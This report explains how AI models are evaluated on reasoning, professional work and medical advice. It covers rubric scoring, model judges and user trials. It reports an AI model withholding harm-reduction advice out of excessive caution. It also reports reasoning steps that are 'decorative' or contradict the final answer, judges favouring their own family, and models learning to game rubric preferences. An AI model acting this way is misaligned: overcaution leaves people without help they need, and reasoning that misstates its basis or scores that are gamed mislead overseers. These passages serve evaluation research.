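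The charity's advisers read every draft, so the trustees mainly need to know the model's single-try accuracy on real enquiries and the share of errors that advisers catch. They would need the floor if they wanted to stop having advisers check the drafts. To measure it, the charity could take 25 enquiries that depend on a deadline, write three variants of each with different names and dates, and run every version four times. A program could check the dates in all 400 answers, which would cost far less than having an adviser mark them.

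### Why open-ended reasoning is harder to score

A program can check an answer that is a date, a puzzle move or a formal proof. Other questions have no reference answer. If a tenant asks whether to accept a landlord's offer or fight an eviction, two good advisers might disagree, so a grader has to judge whether the reply considered the right facts and gave them sensible weight.

People find even narrow judgments of this kind difficult, and so do models. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, two models judged whether a clause was relevant to a school arithmetic problem, and their agreement was closer to chance than to perfect (kappa = 0.32). Deciding which facts are relevant is a large part of advising a tenant, and a tenant's email is much messier than a school arithmetic problem.

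Checkable answers can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that reasoned correctly on those questions would have lost marks.

Evaluators prefer tasks they can score. Kelly and colleagues left out image generation so that they could grade every answer objectively, and most of the best evidence about reasoning comes from mathematics, code and puzzles. Few of these tests provide evidence that their results extend to problems without a right answer, such as giving advice or planning strategy.

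### Whether written reasoning shows how a model got its answer

A correct answer can come from recall, so evaluators may want to read the model's working instead, but it is often unavailable. Shojaee and colleagues chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 partly because their working was visible, unlike that of OpenAI's models at the time.

A model's answer may depend little on the reasoning steps it writes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this in 16 models. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary on tests of sentiment and school mathematics, and the paper calls the rest "decorative". In R1, which learned to reason through trial and error with rewards, over 90% of steps were necessary in mathematics but 40% in judging sentiment. For Grok 4's reasoning mode, the figures were 1.4% on sentiment and 48% on medical questions.

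A low figure doesn't mean the model is hiding anything. A person can see at a glance that a film review is hostile and then list three reasons that played no part in the judgment. Several steps may also repeat the same information, so no single step is necessary. But the figures vary so much by model and task that nobody should assume the working explains the answer. Kelly and colleagues even found responses in which the steps led to the correct result but the final answer was different.

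A model's written reasoning is still useful as an argument that people can check. If a draft gives the date of the notice as 3 March and the tenant's time limit as 28 days, and so puts the deadline at 31 March, an adviser can verify each part, however the model arrived at it. The reasoning is much weaker evidence of what caused the model's answer. If the trustees want to know whether a tenant's surname affected the advice, they should change the surname and run the enquiry again.

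## Testing specialist knowledge and professional work

A housing adviser needs to know the law, but also has to notice when a tenant's email leaves out the date of the eviction notice, and to mention a deadline the tenant didn't ask about. Exams test legal knowledge well but barely test these other skills. Evaluators have therefore been moving to work samples, which are tasks taken from a professional's normal work, such as replying to a client or writing an investment memo. Work samples are much closer to what a buyer wants to know about, but they have no simple answer key, so someone has to judge the results.

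### What a near-perfect exam score shows

MedQA consists of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. In a comparison published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, Gemini answered 97.4% of 500 such questions correctly and GPT answered 94.2%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world*. Two products built for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, answered around 89% correctly.

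These scores show that the models know a lot of medicine and can apply it to a short description of a patient. A model that scored 60% would not be worth testing further. But so many models now score close to 100% that Ethan Goh, who studies clinical AI at Stanford, calls the exams "saturated and less useful for measuring improvement" in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The questions are also old and public, so contamination is likely.

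An exam score is stronger evidence of a person's ability than of a model's. Someone who passes a medical licensing exam has also spent years with patients under supervision, so the examiners can leave out whatever trainees learn and demonstrate on the wards. A model has no such training, so its score is evidence only of how well it answers the kind of question in the exam.

Those questions supply the relevant facts and list the possible answers, so they don't test for omissions, which are the models' main weakness. Artificial Analysis runs a test on medical records called MLCR-AA, which scores accuracy and completeness separately. The highest accuracy score is 98.9%, from GPT-6.2 Sol, but the highest completeness score is only 64.8%, from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

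### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

Graders score most work samples with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rubrics that score a few broad qualities, such as clarity, from "atomic" ones, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question. Atomic rubrics are longer but leave graders less room to disagree.

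*PRBench*, a finance and law benchmark from the company Scale AI, is a good example of how evaluators build a test of specialist knowledge. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals. The lawyers all had law degrees, and the finance specialists had a master's degree, a CFA (a qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years' experience. They wrote 1,100 questions that they or their clients would really ask, then 10 to 30 grading criteria for each question.

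The writer first rates a criterion's importance on a six-level scale from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", then gives it a whole-number weight between −10 and 10. Negative weights are for things a good answer would not contain, such as a discussion of an irrelevant tax rule. A second expert reviews the work. Independent experts later checked the finished criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them.

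To see how the scoring works, suppose a tenant asks the housing charity, "My landlord's notice is dated 3 March and gives me 28 days. Do I have to be out by then?" The model's draft says that the notice runs out on 31 March, that only a court can make the tenant leave, and that a local law centre gives free advice. It also cites an Act that doesn't apply to this kind of tenancy. The law and the weights below are invented.

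| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the tenant need not leave without a court order | +10 | Yes |
| Gives 31 March as the date the notice runs out | +8 | Yes |
| Asks what kind of tenancy it is | +8 | No |
| Tells the tenant to keep paying rent | +5 | No |
| Names a source of free legal help | +3 | Yes |
| Cites a law that does not apply | −7 | Yes |
| Tells the tenant to stop paying rent | −9 | No |

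PRBench's formula adds the weights of all the criteria that the answer meets and divides by the sum of the positive weights:

score = (10 + 8 + 3 − 7) / (10 + 8 + 8 + 5 + 3) = 14 / 34 = 0.41.

A model's overall score is the average over all questions, or zero if the average is negative. To compare categories of criteria, Akyürek and colleagues use a second formula, which rescales scores so that the worst possible answer gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst answer to the tenant would score −16, so the draft gets (14 + 16) / (34 + 16) = 0.60. The same draft therefore scores 0.41 with the first formula and 0.60 with the second, and neither score measures how close it is to being good enough to send.

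Adding up weights also lets small merits make up for a dangerous mistake. A reply that met every positive criterion but told the tenant to stop paying rent would score 25 / 34 = 0.74, well ahead of the draft, even though the tenant could lose their home by following it. The charity's own rule, that a reply is misleading if it could make a tenant miss a deadline or lose a right, avoids this problem. It makes sense to decide by that rule and use the rubric to find out what is wrong with the drafts.

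Writing a good rubric is hard even for experts. One PRBench question is about how a bank can keep enough liquid assets in a crisis. One of its criteria, worth ten points, requires at least three numerical warning signs, so an answer with two excellent ones gets none of those points. Another ten-point criterion requires four separate steps, although the project's guidelines say that a criterion should test only one thing.

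### What models score on professional work

#### Medicine

OpenAI released HealthBench, the first large benchmark of this kind for medicine, in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations with patients or health professionals, and physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for grading the replies, according to The National Law Review's *HealthBench*. Scores rose quickly, with OpenAI reporting 32.0% for GPT-4o and 67.2% for GPT-5 in its thinking mode.

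These scores depend heavily on which conversations and criteria are included. On a subset of hard conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.0% and GPT-5 46.2%. On HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that at least two physicians had validated, they scored 88.7% and 95.7%. These criteria may be easier to meet. But models may also lose some points on the full benchmark because a criterion reflects one physician's preferences, which would make the room for improvement smaller than it looks.

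The successor, HealthBench Professional, came out in April 2026 and uses conversations with clinicians. At least three physicians reviewed every example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of ChatGPT for health workers, and 48.1 without it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians who wrote their own answers scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and web access.

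About a third of the examples came from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations were over-represented by a factor of 3.5, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. Easy questions therefore don't explain the physicians' lower score. But OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. When it published a similar result for the original HealthBench, it conceded that doctors don't usually answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The physicians' score of 43.7 is best read as a sign that the rubrics require more than a busy doctor would write. It is only weak evidence of who gives better care.

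Newer models are ahead of these. Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's separate index of health and medical work in autumn 2026 with 61 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 52.

#### Law and finance

In November 2025 the best scores on PRBench were 0.51 for finance and 0.50 for law, and 0.39 and 0.37 on the hard subsets. Newer models had been steadily improving on older ones, so the best models of late 2026 would very probably score higher.

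The hard-subset scores are not enough to show that AI is unready for professional work, although people often quote them as evidence of this. Akyürek and colleagues chose the hard questions because the tested models did worst on them, which guaranteed low scores. Nobody can tell how far 0.39 is from a professional standard without knowing what a professional would score, and on HealthBench Professional the professionals got less than half the marks.

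The breakdowns are more useful than the total scores. On questions about international corporate tax law, GPT-5 met 64% of the criteria and Grok 4 met 16%, a far bigger gap than the one between their totals. Access to web search raised o3's score on hard legal questions from 0.352 to 0.398 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.297 to 0.255. Akyürek and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to models relying on what they found instead of giving a coherent answer. A law firm that tested a model without search and then bought it with search could therefore get better or worse answers than it did in testing.

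*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) has fewer but much longer tasks. Specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, 38 in all, wrote 80 tasks that they might give to a junior colleague, each calling for a report of several pages. They spent 10 to 20 hours on each task and were not allowed to use a language model. Reviewers sent back 41.4% of the grading criteria for improvement at some stage. The best model at the time, GPT-5 at high effort, scored 65.9%.

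#### Comparing whole pieces of work

Graders can also compare two pieces of work and choose the better one instead of using a rubric. OpenAI's GDPval does this with tasks from occupations across the US economy. Professionals compare a model's work with another professional's, without knowing which is which. This shows how the model's work compares with a real person's, a question PRBench leaves open.

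Artificial Analysis adapted the tasks for GDPval-AA, a test in which Gemini 3 Pro judges the work of two models against each other. GPT-5.2 led an early ranking with a rating of 1,428, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 1,399 and GLM-4.7 with 1,185, as reported in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. On the usual Elo scale, GPT-5.2 would beat Opus 4.5 in 54% of comparisons and GLM-4.7 in 80%. This version costs much less to run, but it omits the most valuable part of the original, the comparison with work by human professionals, so a model could rank first and still produce work that no employer would accept.

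### Harm from what an answer leaves out

A quality score can hide rare, serious mistakes, which matter most in medicine. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark to count them. It starts from 100 cases based on real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. The researchers listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9.

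A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means the doctor should not take it, so recommending it is an error of commission. The further the rating is from 5, the worse the error, but an error counts as severe only if all three physicians called it severe. In one case, a patient with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with extra medication and a slower infusion, and its answer was shown as the weaker example.

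The main score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case has seven actions that an answer should include, and omitting them all would count as one severe, two moderate and four mild errors. Their weights add up to 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. An answer that leaves out only the four mild actions covers 40 / 44, or 91%, of the total weight. One that leaves out only the severe action covers 45%, although it includes six of the seven actions.

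The 2026 version of the study tested 20 general models and four clinical tools. Following their advice would have risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were errors of omission. The researchers also scored an imaginary doctor who does nothing, and found a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system did better than that, which is an important advantage where specialists are scarce, but the worst system's rate was only about a third lower.

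These figures apply if a doctor follows the advice as if it were complete, so they are not rates of injury to patients. They may overstate harm, because the grading program often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add anyway. They may also understate it, because an error that two physicians called severe and one called moderate doesn't count as severe. Wu and colleagues say that the trends are more reliable than the absolute figures, which seems right.

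The researchers also made ten versions of each case by adding details, such as a past illness, that specialists agreed should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on these versions.

An omission can also be deliberate. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale of 0 to 4 across 60 medical scenarios. In a scenario about making a risky behaviour less dangerous (harm reduction), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2, compared with 0.0 for Claude Opus and 0.2 for Gemini. GPT-5.2 did as well as the others on most emergencies, so excessive caution is a more likely explanation than a lack of medical knowledge. A test that counts only harmful statements would reward this caution.

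Before reading any drafts, the charity should write down what a reply must include. Otherwise, an adviser who reads a fluent draft about the notice will easily spot a wrong date but may miss that the draft never mentions the rent.

### General models against clinical tools

A hospital can buy a general model or a tool built for doctors, which searches medical literature and bases its answers on what it finds. General models did better in the *Nature Medicine* study, which included 500 HealthBench tasks and 100 real questions from clinicians as well as the exam questions. Three physicians from a pool of twelve rated each answer to the clinicians' questions without knowing which system wrote it, and preferred the general models for correctness, completeness and clarity.

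The vendors objected to the study. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging contaminated test questions and an undisclosed conflict of interest. The researchers stand by the study and their disclosures. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. The peer reviewers had also worried that general models had trained on the answers to the public questions, so the researchers added the 100 real ones. Adding them was right, and two outside experts told Spichak that they were the most convincing part of the study. One of the experts, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, added that general models would have an advantage because they write more fluently.

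Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error in NOHARM and beat the best general models whichever prompt wording the researchers used. OpenEvidence also ranked ahead in a later preprint, but the company helped develop the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

The two studies' results can be reconciled because one measured exam knowledge and physicians' preferences, while the other measured whether the advice covered a list of necessary actions. A tool can do worse on exams but be better at including necessary actions, such as a follow-up appointment. The studies also tested different sets of products. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most models with extra medical training did no better than general ones. It warns that the models also differed in size and age, so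 the comparison doesn't show that such training is useless.

Buyers should be wary of vendors' headlines. *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026) and AMBOSS's *AI Mode* each use NOHARM results to promote the vendor's own product, with AMBOSS claiming first place in an earlier version. However, Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the four clinical tools. Various products also scored lower when people typed in the cases by hand than when the cases were submitted through an automated connection, although the two rounds took place at different times. A hospital should test the product in the form its doctors will use.

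Adam Rodman, a senior author of NOHARM, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. Other professions may find a similar division of tasks useful. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that one general model led all six of Artificial Analysis's industry rankings, but the order below the top few varied considerably by industry.

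### When a model does the grading

Testing 20 models once on PRBench takes about 390,000 verdicts. That is more than any team of lawyers could supply, so a model judge marks each criterion. A simple percentage is a poor measure of how well the judge agrees with experts.

Suppose the charity lets a model judge mark 200 drafts as misleading or sound, and an adviser marks them too.

| | Judge: misleading | Judge: sound |
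|---|---|---|
| **Adviser: misleading** | 4 | 6 |
| **Adviser: sound** | 6 | 184 |

The judge and the adviser agreed on 188 of the 200 drafts, or 94%, but the judge missed six of the ten misleading drafts. A judge that called every draft sound would have agreed with the adviser 95% of the time.

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Each marker calls 5% of the drafts misleading, so by chance they would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5% of them. Kappa is then

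(0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37.

If half of the drafts had been misleading, the same 94% would have given a kappa of 0.88.

Published judges do well by this measure, at least in comparison with people.

| Benchmark | Judge | Kappa, judge and experts | Kappa, experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.589 |
| PRBench | o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.589 |
| PRBench | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.589 |
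| NOHARM | Gemini 3.5 Flash as final reviewer | 0.804 | 0.784 |

Researchers conclude from such figures that the judge is as good as an expert. The conclusion is fair up to a point, but a kappa of 0.6 would still mean different verdicts one time in five on a criterion that half of the answers meet. Experts can agree more closely when the criteria are clear. In ProfBench, they reached 0.912 on whether an answer met a criterion.

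Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of verdicts, but a bias does not, because it pushes every verdict the same way. Judges tend to favour answers from their own model family, and like human voters, they can prefer a fluent answer with errors to a short correct one. In the ProfBench study, Wang and colleagues measured favouritism towards particular models by calculating how much more generous a judge was than human experts towards each of three models, then taking the gap between the largest and smallest figures. If a judge passed 4% more of one model's criteria than the experts did and 1% fewer of another's, its bias would be 5 points. Giving judges more time to reason tended to make them agree more with experts but also to increase their bias, usually in favour of OpenAI's o3.

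Using the same model to write the criteria is even worse. Wang and colleagues describe a benchmark of research reports for which Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both the criteria and the reference answers. The same model then scored over 97% on it, far ahead of every other system.

One remedy is to use judges from several companies. Wu and colleagues repeated their grading with different judges and found that Claude and Gemini still gave their highest marks to OpenAI's models, so favouritism is an unlikely explanation. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes using juries of models to grade medical harm, since physicians cannot grade everything. A jury helps if its members make different mistakes, but adding more models will not help if they all learned from similar text that a confident tone means a good answer.

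#### Checking a judge before relying on it

The charity could check its judge in a few days. It needs about 150 drafts, of which about 50 are misleading, because a normal sample would contain too few misleading drafts to show what the judge misses. Two advisers should mark the drafts separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and then resolve their disagreements. Their agreement before the discussion, measured by kappa, shows how clear the marking guide is. If they often disagree, the charity should rewrite the guide before concluding that the judge is at fault.

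It should then count missed errors and false alarms separately, since a missed error can lead to a tenant losing their home, while a false alarm takes up two minutes of an adviser's time. If it is comparing several models, it should count them for each one. It can also make a draft with a wrong deadline longer and friendlier to see whether the judge becomes more lenient.

The two rates can also correct the result of the main test. Suppose the judge catches 80% of misleading drafts and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and that it flags 18 of the 200 drafts, or 9%. The estimated share that is really misleading is

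(0.09 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 5.3%.

The estimate is too uncertain and too close to the charity's 5% pass mark to give a clear pass or fail. An adviser would have to mark the drafts, perhaps starting with the 18 that the judge flagged. If the judge had flagged 40, its results alone would have been enough. The charity must also repeat the check whenever the judge's model or instructions change.

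### Which professions and tasks the benchmarks cover

Work samples cover the five professional fields in Peng and colleagues' survey very unevenly.

| Field | Work samples | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | HealthBench Professional, NOHARM | Best system 59.0 (April 2026); risk of severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases |
| Law | PRBench | Best model 0.50, or 0.37 on hard questions (November 2025) |
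| Finance | PRBench, ProfBench | Best model 0.51 on PRBench, or 0.39 on hard questions (November 2025) |
| Psychology | None of the benchmarks above | None |
| Education | None of the benchmarks above | None |

Akyürek and colleagues compare PRBench with nine other professional benchmarks, which cover law, finance, health, consulting and science, but not psychology or education. The list isn't exhaustive, but a plausible reason for the gap is that the quality of an answer in these two fields depends on its later effects, such as what a pupil can do a week after an explanation or how an anxious person fares after a reply. A rubric for a single answer can check that the model mentioned a crisis line, which is worth doing but is a small part of the work.

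Even in the well-covered fields, a benchmark may contain nothing about a buyer's own work. PRBench includes questions from 114 countries and dependencies, but an average of fewer than ten from each. A charity that advises on tenancies in one city might not find a single question about its local law. All the questions in PRBench and ProfBench are in English. Medicine has better language coverage. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes BRIDGE, a benchmark of 87 clinical tasks in nine languages. Even the strongest of the 95 models tested were unreliable on tasks resembling everyday documentation.

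Benchmark questions usually contain important facts that real enquiries often lack. Wu and colleagues added missing details to their cases so that specialists could judge them, and they acknowledge that this may have raised scores. A doctor could have looked for such details in the patient's chart, and a housing adviser would telephone the tenant. PRBench gives credit for pointing out assumptions or asking a follow-up question, but the test ends with that reply, so it doesn't show how the model would have used the missing information.

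Professional work also lasts longer than most tests. At least half of PRBench's conversations have a single question and the longest has ten turns, while an eviction case can last for months and involve several letters, a court form and a landlord who changes their mind. ProfBench's reports are closer to a real assignment, but they use only text and documents that anyone can find online, whereas much office work depends on files that nobody outside the office has seen.

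Some standards are hard to write down. An experienced adviser may know that one landlord always settles before a hearing, or sense from an email that the tenant is too frightened to open the post. Rubrics tend to leave out this kind of knowledge because their writers are told to make every criterion objective enough for most readers to agree on.

Experts also disagree about what good work is, and a single score hides that disagreement. Most of NOHARM's raters worked in academic hospitals, and a rural doctor might reasonably order fewer tests. Wu and colleagues handle this well by putting actions with middling ratings into an "uncertain" category that carries no penalty for harm. When two good advisers would disagree, a fair rubric should accept either answer or give credit for explaining the choice.

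### Whether better rubrics will close the gaps

Rubrics are improving fast, and some of these complaints may soon be out of date. HealthBench's successor followed within about a year, with conversations from clinicians and several rounds of review by physicians. NOHARM added a baseline of doing nothing and a convincing check for contamination. It keeps 70% of its cases private, and it deliberately trained two systems on the public ones to see what cheating would look like. Both systems scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, and none of the evaluated models showed this pattern. Grading has also become cheap. Wang and colleagues put the cost of running ProfBench with o3 at $12.

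More money and experts could fill the gaps in how tests cover languages, local law and missing information, because those gaps come mainly from the choice of questions. Longer projects are harder to test, but tests of long office work already exist.

Money will not help as much with a problem that arises when rubrics are used in training. Chen and colleagues describe how developers now use rubrics to reward models as well as to test them. This is a sensible way to teach a model to mention a follow-up appointment. But a model can also learn what rubric writers tend to like, such as extra warnings and long lists of next steps, and its scores would then rise faster than the quality of its advice. Private questions protect against memorised answers but not against this problem, because private rubrics usually reward the same features as public ones. A buyer can reduce the problem by having its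 own staff write the criteria.

A better rubric still only describes a good answer, and nobody has shown how closely meeting it corresponds to good results for patients or clients. Ghassemi told Spichak that researchers don't yet know enough to say whether any of these tools makes patients healthier. Even complete advice can fail if a doctor skims it or a tenant misunderstands it, and detecting those failures requires testing the tools with people.

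## Testing people who use the model

A user trial measures how well people perform with a model, usually compared with a control group that works without it. It covers steps that a test of the model's outputs leaves out. If tenants wrote to a chatbot directly, they would have to describe their problem, work out which parts of the reply mattered and act on them. A tenant who forgot to mention an eviction notice might get poor advice even from a model that answers questions about housing law correctly.

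### The Oxford trial

In the best-known trial of this kind, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to decide what to do about a medical problem as if they were facing it at home. *Nature Medicine* published the study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in February 2026. Andrew Bean, of the Oxford Internet Institute, also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

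Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors, who had not seen the agreed answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Naming any condition on the doctors' list counted as correct.

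The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Most people did two scenarios, and each group gave 600 answers.

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when given the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users. If a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

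The models made no significant difference to the level of care people chose, which matters more to a patient than naming the condition. Across all four groups, about 43% of the choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing. The models also left people less able to explain their choices.

The 94.9% overstates what users could have achieved, because the models received a complete description written by doctors. The models chose the right level of care in only 56.3% of cases, so a cautious buyer could have rejected them for that job without recruiting any participants.

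### Where the information went

The conversations show two separate losses.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Participant named one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

Some participants never gave the model all the relevant information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, though in seven of those the participant added more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

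Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told The New York Times in *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to the emergency department. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, but a doctor would have asked how it started.

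More information was lost between the models' suggestions and the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

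Asking users for their opinion would not have exposed the problem. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had done no better.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed it

Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, the set of medical exam questions. The models' exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a condition's questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Some exam scores were rough because they were based on few questions, such as the six on tinnitus, but a gap of 60 points is too large for that to explain.

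Exam questions leave out the work of turning a patient's experience into an organised case, which *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the "preformulation gap". The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. If diagnosis depends this much on getting the patient's account, a test that supplies the account leaves out a large part of the work.

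Simulated patients are supposed to fill this gap. The Oxford team had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to use everyday language and not invent symptoms. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, much better than people did. They also varied less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either in all ten attempts or in none.

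The simulation didn't reliably show which cases would cause trouble either. In cases where simulated patients scored ten points higher at choosing care, real people scored only about two or three points higher, and the two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. A likely reason is that a single model played every patient, so they all described their symptoms in much the same way. Some real participants asked only whether stress could be the cause, and one apparently held back symptoms to test the model.

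### Whether newer models would do better

All three models were old when the trial came out. Newer ones know more medicine and may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether this would help real users or just widen the gap between the models' scores and the users' scores.

Most of the evidence about current models still comes from testing them without users. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough 8% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Nobody had to describe their own symptoms or interpret the answers, so these figures could be as misleading as those for the models in the Oxford study.

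Trials in which the public uses a model from 2026 are hard to find. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, compared people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine. Its registry entry lists 6,360 participants, nearly five times as many as in the Oxford trial, and an end date of July 2025.

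The results can be very different when users have some training. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students worked on cases of joint and immune disease. Those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can recognise a sensible suggestion. The cases also left plenty of room for help, since they were hard and nobody in the control group solved the first one. The Oxford result applies to untrained people with common complaints and may not hold for the charity's advisers.

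### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT where people can upload medical records and ask about symptoms. More than 40 million people a day were already asking ChatGPT about their health, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested its triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

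They wrote 60 case descriptions and made 16 versions of each, changing details such as the patient's race or whether a friend had said it was nothing serious. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). In 51.6% of emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

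That figure, which news reports emphasized, rests on very few cases. It represents 33 of 64 answers, all based on four descriptions of two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 answers understated the urgency. The result is good evidence of a problem with particular cases, but it doesn't reliably show how often the product misses emergencies in general.

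OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), of Macquarie University in Sydney, also objected in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the prompt made the model pick a letter and did not let it ask questions. In their experiment, three models rarely chose the letter for emergency care in an asthma case, but all three recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in prose.

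That experiment used 17 scenarios that language models had written. For the latest version of the paper, the researchers ran six models on the original 60 descriptions, and the results on the four emergencies were less favorable to their argument.

| How the case was written | How the model answered | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One letter, with an explanation | 16.7% |
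| As a patient might write it | One letter | 20.8% |
| As a patient might write it | Prose | 50.0% |

In a closer replication, prose made the score worse. The researchers withdrew their claim that natural conversation rescues performance, and narrowed the paper's title and conclusions. They deserve credit for running the replication and reporting it plainly.

The 50% also needs interpreting, because every prose answer that counted as under-triage told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two, and many were more urgent. A typical reply about ketoacidosis told the patient to check their glucose immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high or they couldn't take one. Two model judges had to reduce that advice to a single letter, and they often chose C. One doctor reviewed 23 of the prose answers and considered 20 of them safe, but this is limited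 evidence.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues have shown that the format can change the score a great deal, so 51.6% can't be taken as a fixed property of the product. They have not shown that ChatGPT Health is safe, because they tested several companies' underlying models, not the product, and used only the plainest version of each case. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one emergency in four on those versions, so the 16.7% should be compared with 25%, not 51.6%. The models also had trouble in every format with the asthma case that had no measurements. The doctor who worked on the reply doubted that this case needed the emergency department, but the three physicians on the original study agreed that it did.

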